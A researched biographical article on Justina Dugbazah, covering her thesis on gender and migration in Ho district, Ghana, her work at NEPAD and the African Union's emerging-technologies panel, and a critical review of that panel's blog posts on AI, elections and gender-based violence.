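# Justina Dugbazah: career and work for the African Union's technology panel

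## Education and research on gender and migration, to 2012

Justina Dugbazah is a researcher in gender and development who worked for NEPAD, the development body of the African Union (AU). She later worked in the secretariat of the AU's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), a group of ten experts who advise the AU and its member states, and is a named contributor to the panel's blog posts, some of which are about artificial intelligence. Her own research examined what happens to farming households in south-eastern Ghana when a member migrates.

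The AU is an organisation of 55 states whose secretariat, the AU Commission, is in Addis Ababa. NEPAD, the New Partnership for Africa's Development, began as a programme. According to AUDA-NEPAD, as the body is now called, African heads of state launched it at a summit in Lusaka in July 2001, with a secretariat in Midrand, South Africa. They wanted to end poverty and tie African economies more closely to each other and to the world economy, and they promised faster progress for disadvantaged groups, including women. In 2010 an AU summit turned the secretariat into the NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency and brought it into the AU's structures to give technical help in carrying out AU plans. In July 2018 the AU Assembly endorsed a further reform that turned the agency into the African Union Development Agency, or AUDA-NEPAD. Its main task is to speed up Agenda 2063, the AU's 50-year development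 plan.

Dugbazah received her PhD from the University of Birmingham for the thesis *Gender, migration and rural livelihoods in Ghana* (2008), supervised by Lynne Brydon and Insa Nolte. An undated biography on Africa Portal, a website for research on African policy, describes the degree as one in gender and development. The university's catalogue gives the department as West African Studies, in the School of Historical Studies, and the library files the thesis under anthropology and the history of Africa as well as under women and the family.

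She also did research and taught at Birmingham, and worked on policy in Ottawa, before she went to NEPAD. According to her Africa Portal biography, she had worked between development policy and practice for more than 12 years, with donors, universities, civil society organisations and faith-based groups. Her listed interests include rural livelihoods and migration, which are the subject of her thesis, as well as micro-credit and human rights.

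### The thesis on Ho district

Dugbazah examined how gender, migration and rural livelihoods affect one another. She argued that policymakers working on migration and livelihoods tend to leave out gender, although men and women experience migration differently. She combined existing sources with data from her own six months of fieldwork in 2005 and 2006 in three villages of Abutia, in Ghana's Ho district.

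Abutia is a small place whose people are Ewe, a group living in south-eastern Ghana and across the border in Togo. *Re-defining pre-colonial ewe polities* (Verdon, 1980) describes it as one of the colonial administration's "Divisions", under a paramount chief, with only three villages, Teti, Agove and Kloe, each with its own chief. If there were still only three in 2005, Dugbazah covered every village in the division. Her study is still a narrow base for claims about anywhere else. Neighbouring villages under one paramount chief probably share many customs on land and marriage, and where customs do not vary it is hard to tell which of a household's troubles come from migration and which from the customs.

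Dugbazah found that most migrants were men, though a growing number were women. Research elsewhere in Ghana suggests that this balance depends a good deal on place and period. In *Of Local Places and Local People*, Darkwah and colleagues (2016) interviewed pairs of adults and young people from 24 households, some with migrants and some without. They traced migration from northern Ghana to colonial policies that secured labour for the mines in the south, and found that more women began to leave in the 1980s. This fits the growing number of women migrants that Dugbazah saw in Ho, though the north has its own history and the timing may differ.

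Dugbazah writes that leaving empowered migrants, both men and women, in some cases and made them more vulnerable in others. It also affected the livelihood and division of labour of the households they left. A family farm depends heavily on its members' work, so when one leaves, the others can work longer, hire somebody, or farm less. Much of the thesis concerns what women do when they face that choice after a man leaves.

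Her conference paper on the same district, *Negotiating boundaries of womanhood*, argues more bluntly that rural women already had less access to resources and lower social standing than men, and that the departure of male relatives made this worse. (The programme prints her first name as Justine.) Women's responsibilities grew, but their position in the household and the village did not change. They looked for a place in new social and economic arrangements, and tried through them to build different identities and contest their marginal position. Dugbazah calls the results conflicting and often ambivalent, which seems a fair description, since a woman may run a farm without gaining the authority that normally comes with it.

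Other Ghanaian research supports both parts of this finding. *From Sunrise to Sunset*, an interview study in Builsa District, describes wives who had to work the farm and feed the children while also supporting their absent husband's extended family. *Out-Migration of Married Women and Experiences of Left-Behind Husbands in Nandom* cites research by Abutima (2019) on couples in northern Ghana, which found that husbands kept their power over household decisions whether they left or stayed. Wives at home still consulted their absent husbands before making some decisions. This strongly supports Dugbazah's point that women can take on more work without gaining authority, because the research covers both husbands and wives who migrated. If absence alone moved authority to the spouse at home, the husbands who left would have lost some of theirs.

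The extra work may also be linked to the small share of women among the migrants. *On Women's Shoulders* (2026), based on ethnographic fieldwork in the Bono and Bono East regions in 2022 and 2023, introduces the term "care-based immobility" for the way caring for others keeps women in place. Men there often left in response to environmental stress, which changed women's duties and their chances of moving. If the same thing happened in Ho, male migration was partly self-sustaining, because each man who left made it harder for a woman in his household to follow. Most migrants would then be men even if women wanted to go just as much. The growing number of women migrants that Dugbazah reports would need a separate explanation, perhaps that some households had somebody else to take over the care.

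### When money sent home makes up for lost labour

The usual argument that a household gains from migration is based on remittances, the money that migrants send home. A son or husband is expected to earn more in town than he added to the harvest and send back part of the difference, which the family uses to hire a labourer in his place. For this to work, the money has to arrive and cover the labourer's wage, and the person running the farm has to be able to spend it.

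A survey from the same region gives some reason to doubt that wages stay the same while this happens. *Effects of Migration on the Livelihood of Rural Households* (2015), a University of Ghana master's thesis, surveyed 202 household heads in Kpando District. Income from migration and remittances differed significantly from farming income, and the thesis attributes migration to that gap. But migration also made labour expensive, which raised the cost of growing food and hurt food crops. A remittance that would have paid for a replacement when one man left may not be enough after many of his neighbours have left too. Borrowing offered little help, since most farmers had no access to finance and the few who did called it inadequate.

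A household can therefore have more cash but less food, and the person who receives the money may not be the one who bears the loss. Dugbazah's approach adds to a household survey here, because a survey that records one income for each household cannot show whether a wife's working day has lengthened or whether she can spend a remittance without asking first. The Kpando figures are also useful because they provide a mechanism, rising wages, that an account of gender roles alone would miss.

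### From the villages to policy

Dugbazah's policy argument follows from this. A planner who treats the household as a single unit will count a remittance as a gain for everyone in it and overlook the extra work. Suppose an agricultural office offers fertiliser on credit to heads of household. If the registered head is a husband working in Accra, the offer goes to him rather than to the woman who is farming, and she may have no standing to accept it. This can happen without any hostility to women in the office, simply because nobody asked who does the work.

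Asking that question is called gender mainstreaming, which means checking how every policy affects women and men differently, instead of running separate women's projects. The United Nations took up the idea at its 1995 conference on women in Beijing. The Africa Portal biography lists it among Dugbazah's areas of expertise. In the fertiliser example, a separate women's project might add a small fund for wives and leave the main scheme as it was, while mainstreaming would change the rule about who can sign for the credit.

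Dugbazah rightly says that planners need to know the conditions of rural households before they design anything. She also predicts that policies designed with gender in mind will significantly improve the economic situation of rural communities. A study of how households cope with migration can reveal a problem, but showing that a remedy works would call for comparing places that adopted such a policy with places that did not. The Kpando results also suggest that the main constraint may be that hardly any farmers can get credit, in which case expanding credit might do more good than redesigning the existing schemes. Dugbazah could reasonably answer that the new credit would still go to the men on the register.

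### The 2012 book

In 2012 Dugbazah published *Gender, Livelihoods and Migration in Africa*. It proposes a theory of gender and migration, and claims that most of her findings from the Abutia villages hold for Africa generally. The publisher was Xlibris, a self-publishing firm, so the book did not go through the outside review that a university press normally arranges. Brydon, whom Dugbazah thanks for her guidance, wrote the foreword. She had co-supervised the thesis, so she knew the research well but her foreword is not an independent assessment. None of this makes the book wrong, but three villages in one Ewe division provide little evidence for a claim about the whole continent.

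Other research supports some of these findings better than others. The broadest, that a departure changes the livelihood and division of labour of those who stay, probably holds almost everywhere, but it is so general that it would be surprising if it didn't. The finding that women take on more work without gaining much authority has support from several parts of Ghana, which is much stronger evidence than three villages but still covers only one country. The finding that migrants are mostly men is the least safe to generalize, since the Nandom study concerns wives who leave and husbands who stay, which shows that the pattern can reverse even within Ghana.

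*Parenthood and Women's Subjective Well-being in a Low-income, High-fertility Context* describes rural Gaza Province in Mozambique, where families live mainly from rain-fed subsistence farming and many men leave to work, especially in South Africa. Women there already do most of the farm work, so a man's departure probably reduces farm labour less than it would where husbands and wives farm together. Earlier research by Agadjanian and colleagues, which the study draws on, found that the effect of men's migration on their wives' health and well-being varied with the migration's economic and social outcomes. The returns from working abroad had also become more variable.

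This is consistent with Dugbazah's view that migration matters for the women who stay behind, and it counts against assuming that they generally end up worse off. A husband's departure can help or harm his wife, depending on whether he finds work and what he sends back. A theory for the whole continent would have to predict the outcome from who leaves, who was doing the farm work before, and what it costs to replace them. Evidence from Abutia can suggest those conditions, but testing them requires research in places where they differ.

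## From gender specialist at NEPAD to the technology panel's secretariat

Dugbazah's first known work at NEPAD was on gender. In July 2012 she spoke in Geneva to the Trade and Development Board of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. She was then Project Manager, Anglophone Countries, in the NEPAD Gender and Development Programme. The undated biography on Africa Portal lists her as a project manager in NEPAD's gender and parliamentary affairs division. These may be the same job, since a programme can be part of a division, or two successive jobs.

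Her Geneva talk was mainly an account of what NEPAD had done for women traders and producers. In *The NEPAD Agency's Role in Empowering African Women through Trade and Investment*, Dugbazah (2012) reported that women's groups in Kenya, Nigeria and the Gambia had received 145 food-processing machines. Another 31 rural groups in five countries had received awards for business training and work such as soap making and baking. These figures count what the agency handed out and don't show whether anyone's income rose. Her own thesis gives a reason to ask, because a woman who runs a machine may not control the income from it. Most of the measures were separate projects for women, and gender mainstreaming appears only in her call for trade and investment policy itself to respond to gender.

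According to an undated author biography on Everand, an e-book service, Dugbazah was also an associate of the University of Pretoria's Institute of Women's and Gender Studies and an external examiner in international relations at the University of the Witwatersrand during these years. The biography uses the agency's name from before the AUDA-NEPAD reform, so it was probably written by 2019.

Her name next appears in the African Union's *Gene Drives for Malaria Control and Elimination in Africa* (2018), one of the technology panel's first reports, which lists her at the NEPAD Agency without a job title. In March 2019, the NEPAD Agency's *Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue on Innovation and Emerging Technologies* (2019), a concept note for a training event, gives her title as Senior Programme Officer: Education and Social Development, in the agency's hub for industrialisation, science, technology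 and innovation. A news item on the same event, AUDA-NEPAD's *Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue on Innovation and Emerging Technologies* (2019), calls her "Senior Education Officer", which looks like a loose version of the same title. She therefore changed posts between July 2012 and March 2019, but the dated documents do not show exactly when, or how she moved from gender work to work on malaria mosquitoes.

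Dugbazah's role in the panel's work then grew. In 2018 Aggrey Ambali, who also headed the science hub, coordinated the secretariat. By April 2021 Dugbazah was signing as acting coordinator. A year later AUDA-NEPAD's *African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies Appoints Two New Members* (2022) listed her as Senior Programme Officer for Education and Social Development and as coordinator of both the panel and its training programme.

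### The panel and its first reports

The idea of a panel came from African science ministers. According to *Setting the Context*, Dugbazah's slides for a 2021 training event, the ministers asked on 31 October 2015 for a way to inform people about the benefits and perceived risks of new technologies and the regulation they would need. The AU summit endorsed the request in January 2016. The NEPAD Agency and the AU Commission were to advise member states on coming technologies and set up a system for getting expert advice. AU Commission chairperson Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma appointed ten experts in October 2016.

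AfriAlliance's *AU Commission appoints High Level African Panel on Emerging Technologies* (2017) gives her reasons. She said that new technologies can cause controversy because they mix benefits with possible harm, and that member states and regional economic communities (blocs of neighbouring countries) should have a pool of experts to draw on. The first co-chairs were Calestous Juma of Harvard University, who wrote a 2016 book on why people resist new technologies, and Yaye Kène Gassama of Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar. Juma died before the first reports came out, and Gassama carried on as chair.

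Many of the original ten members worked in biology or medicine. Gassama is a plant biotechnologist, and others came from public health, medical research and agricultural genetic engineering. None held a listed post in AI, though Oye Ibidapo-Obe was a systems engineer. William Wasswa, a biomedical engineer at Mbarara University in Uganda who headed an AI laboratory, joined only in April 2022, after the panel had published a report on AI in 2021. He and Abubakar Sani Sambo, a Nigerian mechanical engineer, filled two seats left empty by deaths.

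The panel carried out a survey to find technologies of economic importance to Africa and chose ten, according to AUDA-NEPAD. Two were for health (gene drives and new kinds of medicine), two for energy (microgrids and better batteries) and three for food and water (farm drones, urban farming and water purification). The other three were AI, 3D printing and gene editing, which the panel classed as synthetic biology.

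The panel's first three reports covered gene drives, drones for farming, and microgrids, which are small local electricity networks. A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a population because far more than the usual half of the offspring inherit it. The panel considered it as a way to make mosquitoes die out or stop carrying malaria. Rachel Chikwamba, a panel member from South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, writes in *The African Union Panel on Emerging Technologies* that the AU's education, science and technology ministers endorsed the reports in January 2018, and that the AU's Executive Council and then the heads of state adopted them that month. The public launch followed in Kigali on 8 June.

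In Cairo that September, the panel chose AI, blockchain and next-generation batteries as its next subjects. Blockchain had not been on its list of ten, so the panel evidently treated the list as a guide.

### How a report is made, and whose views it contains

Once the panel has picked a subject, its secretariat, staffed by AUDA-NEPAD and the AU Commission, helps with the research and writing, collects the experts' submissions, and makes the style consistent. It also keeps the project on schedule and within budget. The finished report goes to the chairperson of the AU Commission, who passes it to the AU summit through the bodies that prepare the summit's business. A single government can also ask the panel for advice if the question matters for cooperation in its region.

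The panel can intervene well before a text is final. At its April 2022 meeting, it approved the method for researching, drafting and checking a supplementary report on gene drives. It also approved a policy document on genome editing, on condition that the drafters incorporate its comments. If MESA's *Gene drives for malaria control and elimination in Africa, second edition*, published in March 2025, is the supplementary report under a new name, it came out almost three years after the panel approved the method.

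AUDA-NEPAD states that the conclusions and recommendations are those of the panel members, regardless of who drafted them, so the reports are poor evidence of what Dugbazah thinks. The gene drives report lists her twice, among 13 people in the secretariat and among 11 researchers. Most of the secretariat is missing from the list of researchers, so her inclusion is good evidence that she did research for the report. But the credit is joint and isn't divided by chapter. As a gender specialist, Dugbazah may have written the report's short passage on gender impact, but Roseanne Diab, a panel member who directs an organisation on gender in science and technology, is at least as plausible a source.

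A staff member can also draft a recommendation she disagrees with, because her job is to express the panel's conclusion. Dugbazah's signed work and public statements are better evidence of her own views, although she was speaking as an AUDA-NEPAD official in those too.

The secretariat may still have had considerable influence, because the people who gather the evidence affect what a panel sees, and ten eminent people who meet occasionally cannot check everything. The panel probably depended more on its drafters and outside experts for AI than for gene drives, where several members knew the science. That is a guess about how such bodies usually work, and it cannot show which sentences Dugbazah wrote.

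### The Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue

Dugbazah's own work is easier to follow in the Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue, a training programme on new technologies for senior African officials. The NEPAD Agency had consulted officials, researchers and regulators from 40 member states, who wanted senior policymakers to know more about these technologies. The agency's *APET endorse executive programme on innovation, emerging technologies* (2018) records that the panel approved the format at its Cairo meeting. The programme began that December at a science forum in South Africa. The panel acts as its steering committee, and the African Union Leadership Academy certifies those who complete a course.

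The first Dialogue took place in Johannesburg from 25 to 27 March 2019, with 40 participants from 22 countries. AUDA-NEPAD's work programme, *1st Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue on Innovation and Emerging Technologies* (2019), lists Dugbazah as facilitator for the first day, when she was to lead the introductions, explain the purpose of the event and make the closing announcements. Panel members and outside speakers gave the lectures. Diab had the session on gender in science and technology, the subject closest to Dugbazah's training. According to AUDA-NEPAD, Dugbazah said that Agenda 2063 and the AU's ten-year science strategy underscored the importance of science and technology for Africa's development.

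On the third day she was to facilitate three hours on "perception management and communication". The phrases "myths and barriers" and "perception change" in the concept note suggest that the organisers wanted officials to become more favourable to new technologies as well as better informed. These aims can conflict, because an official deciding whether to allow a gene drive trial has to be able to say no. The concept note listed a discussion of risk-benefit analysis for the second day. No session in the final programme has that name, though the subject may have come up in others.

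The Dialogue moved online when the pandemic began. Dugbazah's *Setting the Context* slides come from the fourth one, held in April 2021 on farming and food security. They mostly cover the AU decisions behind the programme, with very little on farming, which fits her role as coordinator.

The programme also ran courses in single countries. A schedule from AUDA-NEPAD (2021) for meetings in Nigeria that May lists her as presenting the AU's science strategy on three successive days, first to education policymakers, then to education practitioners, and then to people interested in innovation and entrepreneurship. On a fourth day she was to explain the plans for the Dialogue to the local team. The schedule does not prove that each session took place.

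She gave the opening remarks at the fifth Dialogue, in September 2021, as acting coordinator. The universities of Oxford and Cape Town helped to organise the event, which focused on health research and the pandemic. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *The 5th Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue* (2021), she said the pandemic had shown the importance of research and investment, and that the organisers were using the Dialogue to press African leaders for more of both. Her position was clearer than in her 2019 remarks, though she was again speaking for the organisations she named.

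John Mugabe, a professor of innovation policy at the University of Pretoria who spoke later at the same event, wanted governments to rely less on "experts" who know little of local politics and society. He thought policy would improve if politicians and civic groups helped make it. An expert panel that reports to heads of state is open to that criticism. The Dialogue only partly answers it, because the people it brings in are mostly senior officials, with some places for researchers, companies, and youth and women's groups.

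### Her article on the panel

Dugbazah also published a signed opinion article, *The African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies*, on AUDA-NEPAD's website. The article is undated. In it, she mentions the Kigali launch of June 2018 and says the panel is analysing four more technologies: gene editing, AI, blockchain and batteries. In September 2018 the panel had chosen only the last three, so she probably wrote the article after that.

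The article's latest possible date is less certain. It describes AI as still under analysis, but that doesn't prove it is older than the panel's 2021 AI report, because AUDA-NEPAD's page on the panel also has AI under analysis and lists Wasswa and Sambo, who joined in 2022. Dugbazah does not mention the pandemic, which hints at a date before the spring of 2020. The most likely date is 2019 or early 2020, but the evidence is weak.

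In the article, Dugbazah mainly argues that African leaders need evidence-based options before they decide on new technologies, and that the panel can supply them. She opens by quoting Juma on the need for social institutions to adapt along with technology. She calls the first three reports valuable resources for building a culture of science and expects the panel's advisory role to expand over the next five to ten years.

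It is hard to tell how much of this is personal. Long passages, including those on the panel's future, match AUDA-NEPAD's page on the panel almost word for word. She may have written that page too, or taken her text from it. Either way, the article reads like an official introduction to the panel. It does not mention women or gender, although her earlier work centred on how policy affects women.

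Its most contestable claim, which Dugbazah attributes to the panel, is that Africa should not play a "waiting game" over rules for upcoming technologies, and that countries should use regional integration to agree on common policies and procedures. She presumably accepts this view, since she gives it without criticism and praises the reports that contain it.

The main objection to regulating early is that nobody yet knows what the rules would have to address. The panel expected gene drives to take many years to reach the field, and its report covers two different designs, one that shrinks a mosquito population and one that alters it so that it cannot pass on malaria. Legislators writing a law in 2018 would have had to guess at the risks of both. A law that was too strict could stop African laboratories from doing the research needed to correct it, and one that was too lax could allow something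 dangerous. Harmonisation makes this worse because a bad rule is harder to repeal when many countries share it. Regulators also have limited time, and work on a technology that may never arrive would take them away from the medicines and pesticides already on sale.

The panel's partial reply is in the African Union's gene drives report, which recommends that regulators adapt existing guidelines and pass new laws only where necessary. It also proposes testing in phases, so that the rules can be tightened or loosened as evidence comes in. Chikwamba likewise wants regulation that does not unduly burden adoption, and room for people who disagree. These proposals address the worry about rigid laws, but they do not settle which technology a health ministry with few staff should prepare for first.

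The reply seems strong enough for gene drives. Mosquitoes cross borders, so if a country waits, its neighbour may make the decision for it. The report also warns of misuse and improper trials, which could happen long before any product is ready. The case is weaker for microgrids, because a village electricity network stays in one place, and if one country regulates it badly, others can learn from the mistake. Common technical standards might make equipment cheaper, but that is a reason to harmonise eventually and hardly a reason to hurry. AI is in between, because software crosses borders easily but changes much faster than dozens of governments can revise a common rule. The article applies the "waiting game" argument to new technologies in general and does not discuss which of them it fits.

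## The panel's blogs on technology, gender and AI

The APET secretariat also writes blog posts on the panel's behalf, and AUDA-NEPAD publishes each year's posts as a volume called *Blogging for Impact*. Dugbazah is the first of five "featured bloggers" in the volume by Dugbazah, Glover and colleagues (2022), which has 29 entries, including a webinar report and two calls for writers. The volume by Ambali, Dugbazah and colleagues (2023) has 27 posts and adds a sixth blogger, Aggrey Ambali, who had coordinated the secretariat in 2018.

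Most of the posts are about farming, health, water or trade. No title in the 2022 volume mentions AI, while three in 2023 do and a fourth mentions machine learning.

The posts on AI and gender have no individual bylines. Each ends with that year's full list of names under the heading "APET Secretariat", and the recommendations are in the panel's name ("APET urges", "APET recommends"). The posts are therefore the group's work and do not show which parts Dugbazah wrote.

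### A typical post: forest fires in Tanzania

A typical post starts with a development problem and the relevant AU commitments. It then proposes a technology, lists African examples and closes with recommendations from the panel. AUDA-NEPAD's *AI-Enhanced Fire-Fighting*, published on 21 September 2023, follows this order closely.

Tanzania has about 33 million hectares of forest, and the bloggers report that it lost slightly over 400,000 hectares a year to deforestation between 1990 and 2010. They name farming, logging, mining and construction as the main causes, and add that wildfires have made the problem worse. The rest of the post is mostly about wildfires.

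Their own figures suggest that this is the wrong target. Tanzania lost about 3.01 million hectares of tree cover between 2001 and 2022, but only 8,810 hectares of that, or roughly 0.3%, was lost to fire. The true share may be higher, since people also burn forest to make fields and the figures may count that as farming. But even if it were ten times higher, fire would still account for only a small part of the loss.

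Software scans satellite images and camera footage for smoke or heat, and sensors measure temperature, humidity and wind. A separate model uses weather, terrain and vegetation to predict where fires are likely. According to the bloggers, Tanzania's forest service already uses such a model and AI cameras, South Africa's national parks have similar cameras, and Kenya's wildlife service tracks fires by satellite. They do not report how many fires any of these systems detected. The footnotes are also weak; judging by its web address, the one for the Kenyan example leads to an article about monitoring crops.

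There is better evidence that satellites help. *Fighting wildfires with satellite data in Tanzania* (2022), from the European weather satellite agency EUMETSAT, describes how the authorities went from relying largely on lookout towers to using satellite data within about ten years. The bloggers rightly say that sorting the images is slow and expensive. AI could speed this up, but they don't show that it has done so in Tanzania.

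The panel then recommends that warnings reach every community, that AI systems allocate resources fairly, and that designers of firefighting robots limit the environmental damage. The post does not mention robots earlier. It mentions a more useful idea only in passing, using machine learning to map how past forest loss relates to its causes. That could at least help a forest agency decide where to act on farming and logging.

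### The post on ethical AI

AUDA-NEPAD's *A New Dawn*, published on 9 August 2023, is the series' main statement on AI governance. It starts with a 2021 count by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, which found 213 AI applications made in or for Africa, across 33 industries. The examples include rapid HIV testing in South Africa and drones that helped catch more than a dozen poachers in Kenya's Maasai Mara within nine months.

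The bloggers warn that AI can make hacking, malicious software and surveillance more effective, that authoritarian governments could use it against political rivals, and that it can perpetuate bias. They also complain that Africa has no common AI strategy, and that most money for AI research comes from abroad and draws priorities away from African experts who know local norms.

Their main safeguard is the continental strategy that the panel was then drafting. Under it, member states would set up regulators, adopt codes of ethics for people who work with AI, and agree on a common legal framework. Schools and universities would teach an AI ethics that draws mainly on African values and puts marginalised communities first. The bloggers do not say which values they mean or what to do when African societies disagree about them.

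A bigger difficulty is that the plan relies on governments, which are among the likely abusers of AI, to restrain it. If a ministry buys a system to watch the opposition, a regulator that answers to the same cabinet probably won't stop it. A common African law might help by setting limits from outside, but a government that wants to spy on its rivals could ignore it or refuse to join. The post does not discuss independent courts, a right of appeal for people harmed by a system, or public disclosure of what the state has bought. It also does not mention women, though its concern for marginalised communities might cover some of them.

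One of the post's sources is more specific. *Digital Transformation and the Future of Democracy* (2019) is a conference booklet from Club de Madrid, a group of former heads of state and government. A background paper in it proposes judging a system by how many people it affects, whether they can realistically get redress, how badly it could disadvantage them, and how powerful its operators are. A public benefits system would then get more scrutiny than a factory robot, which seems a sensible way for a regulator with few staff to set priorities.

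The bloggers cite this booklet when they credit Claudia Aranda with co-founding an "African AI Ethics Alliance", whose principles, they claim, guide governments, businesses and civil society groups across Africa. A programme printed before a 2019 conference could at most show that the alliance existed, and other traces of it are hard to find. The bloggers also credit Noopur Raval with co-founding an initiative that uses AI for social good in Africa, and count her among their "African AI visionaries". Raval's CV (2024) lists research posts at New York University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, and work on AI in the global South. That doesn't rule out the initiative, but the claim needs a better source than the UN-Habitat publication on AI and cities that they cite.

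The bloggers offer little evidence for the benefits they claim for AI. They write that it is transforming education for many people in Africa and has significantly raised standards of health care, but give no figures for either. For education they cite an opinion paper about ChatGPT, which is very unlikely to have measured results in African schools.

The African Union has since addressed one of their complaints. According to the AU, its Executive Council adopted the *Continental AI Strategy* in July 2024. The strategy lists human rights, inclusion and ethics among its guiding principles, and AUDA-NEPAD followed it with a roadmap, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* (2025). Governments can work from these documents, but the strategy is not law, and its adoption does not show that any state has limited its own surveillance.

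Evidence on the benefits is still thin. An undated page from CIPIT reports that Google's flood forecasts now cover about 460 million people in more than 40 African countries. That is a much larger deployment than any in the 2023 post, but the figure is for people covered, not those who received a warning in time and acted on it. allAfrica's *A $3.7m Initiative Launches to Advance Ethical Ai in Africa and Asia* reports that a group of funders and research bodies began a programme in October 2025 to study the social benefits and risks of AI in both regions, which suggests that these are not yet well understood.

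### The post on AI in elections

AUDA-NEPAD's *Empowering Fair And Inclusive Elections* (2023), published on 17 October, is the last post in that year's series and much less cautious. The bloggers argue that African elections often fall short of free and fair because voters are disengaged and turnout is low. This diagnosis is odd, because a vote can be fair or rigged at any level of turnout. They also mention violence and annulled results, but most of their proposed remedies concern turnout.

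They want AI to find unregistered voters, answer questions through chatbots, detect misinformation, and help register voters and count votes. Campaigns would use it to follow opinion on social media and predict who is likely to vote.

The post lists about nine African examples, several of which are websites, phone apps or payment services with no obvious AI in them. Some footnotes also do not fit the text. The one for a South African site called Vote Compass leads to a New Zealand news page. The source for the claim that Kenyans can register to vote through M-PESA, a mobile money service, is a 2009 Reuters article.

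The most important example is iVerify, which the bloggers describe as a Nigerian start-up that fights election misinformation. It is a project of the UN Development Programme, which piloted it in Zambia's 2021 election, according to UNDP's *AI-powered fact-checking tool iVerify, piloted during Zambia election, shows global promise* (2021). Akinwale (2023) reports in *IPC Launches App to Tackle Misinformation, Fake News* that the Nigerian version was publicly unveiled in December 2023. That was more than nine months after the presidential election and nearly two months after the blog post.

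The source the bloggers cite for iVerify describes different tools. Wilkinson (2023), in *Nigerian fact checkers fight election misinformation with Full Fact's AI Tools*, writes about software from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity where she works. On an average day, the software gave 23 Nigerian fact-checkers more than 40,000 checkable claims from over 80 media sources. The fact-checkers had picked out 25 claims to assess by the time she wrote. These figures show how AI can help people search far more material than they could read.

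They cannot show an effect on voters, because Wilkinson wrote five days before the election. The bloggers still conclude that Nigeria's use of AI against misinformation "exemplifies the positive impact of AI on voter participation". Another of their footnotes links to a Premium Times article which, judging by its web address, reports that the trend of low turnout in Nigerian elections continues.

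The post recommends a regulatory framework for fair and transparent use, and public education to build trust, but it hardly discusses the risks. Research ICT Africa's *decoding the ballot* points out that AI makes large-scale manipulation cheap, that a few big technology firms control the platforms where people discuss politics, and that some security forces are adopting AI surveillance. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, published a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence and the integrity of African elections*, which adds that AI-generated disinformation can discredit the bodies that run elections.

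Some of the tools the bloggers recommend could also do harm. A campaign that can predict who will vote can use that prediction to discourage its opponents' supporters from voting. Another background paper in the Club de Madrid booklet called for binding global standards against microtargeting (sending different political messages to narrow groups of voters). The secretariat cited that booklet in August and recommended targeted voter outreach in October. Reminding people to register is more defensible than tailoring propaganda, but the post gives no rule for telling them apart.

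*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Transparent Elections* (2024), which Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa wrote with the secretariat, corrects part of this. It names surveillance, inaccurate facial recognition and algorithmic bias as dangers, but it also recommends AI surveillance of polling stations without explaining how to keep it from intimidating voters. The list of bloggers places Dugbazah at The Sahara Institute and four of the others at AUDA-NEPAD.

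The fact-checking tools have lasted. Full Fact (2024) counted 15 African organisations among the 45 that used its software that year, and UNDP (2026) relaunched iVerify in Zambia in February 2026, before that year's general election. *Comparing Fact-checking Efforts across Five Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) analysed 1,093 pieces of fact-checking material from iVerify in five countries, including Nigeria and Zambia. The study is good evidence of what the fact-checkers covered and how their work became established. Published fact-checks can't show whether anyone changed their mind or voted, so the 2023 claim about participation remains unsupported.

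### School violence and women in politics

The posts on gender are closest to Dugbazah's own field. AUDA-NEPAD's *Combating School-Related Gender-Based Violence In Africa Using Digital Technologies* (29 May 2023) cites a 2022 journal article for its figure that between 46% and 78% of teenage schoolgirls in Africa have suffered such violence. A range that wide probably combines very different places or definitions, but even 46% would be very high.

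Many girls never report what happened to them, for reasons that the bloggers say include shame, fear of retaliation and the belief that offenders go unpunished. The panel recommends teacher training, counselling, clearer laws and work with religious and traditional leaders, then discusses apps, maps and chatbots.

The bloggers offer much weaker evidence for the technology than for the problem. They write that reports of sexual violence rose after the launch of Kenya's Speak Up app, but they do not say by how much, and the only footnote leads to the app's download page. They credit Uganda's U-Report with more than 120,000 reports of violence against children in a year, without citing a source. They concede that statistics on chatbots "may be limited", and their example is an assistant that told refugees in a Kenyan camp about available services.

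More reports would be welcome if they mean that more girls trust the system. Someone then has to act on them, which is a particular concern when the offender is a teacher and the complaint goes back to the school. Dugbazah's thesis found that women in Abutia could take on more responsibility without gaining authority. A girl with a reporting app may similarly be able to complain but have no influence over what follows.

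AUDA-NEPAD's earlier post, *Leveraging Smart Technologies To Tackle Gender-Based Violence In Africa* (2022), is more careful about this kind of problem. It recommends putting survivors' needs and wishes at the centre of design, and warns that a survivor may be in more danger if other people can see on her phone that she has contacted a support service. The 2023 post promises confidentiality but does not mention this risk. The 2022 warning is close to the reasoning in Dugbazah's research, because both concern who controls a resource inside the home as well as who owns it.

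AUDA-NEPAD's *Empowering Women's Political Participation Through The Adoption Of Gender-Responsive Innovative Technologies*, published on 7 September 2023, also starts with a reliable figure. Women held 24% of Africa's 12,113 parliamentary seats, according to International IDEA's 2021 survey. International IDEA reported that their share had reached 25% by 2024. At one percentage point every three years, women would need about 75 more years to hold half the seats.

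The bloggers say harassment, hostile politics and parties that exclude women hold women back in politics. They suggest that women campaign on social media and use AI to study public opinion. They mention a Nigerian project that uses AI to find potential voters and a South African tool, still in development, to track gender equality laws, but they don't show that either helped a woman win a seat. If party leaders choose the candidates, a woman with a large online following still needs their approval. Her popularity might give her some leverage, but the bloggers don't make that argument or discuss how parties select candidates.

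Social media can also make the harassment worse. *Activists and lawyers call for urgent action* (humanrightsdefenders.blog, 2026) cites a 2021 report on 137 women parliamentarians in 50 African countries, of whom 46% had faced sexist attacks online and 42% had received threats of death, rape, beating or abduction, often through social media. The secretariat's post, published two years after that report, warns only briefly about online abuse and gives no figures. *Online Abuse is Real Violence* (Hounton, 2026) includes deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, among the forms of abuse that silence African women. The secretariat's post discusses AI only as a help to women in politics.

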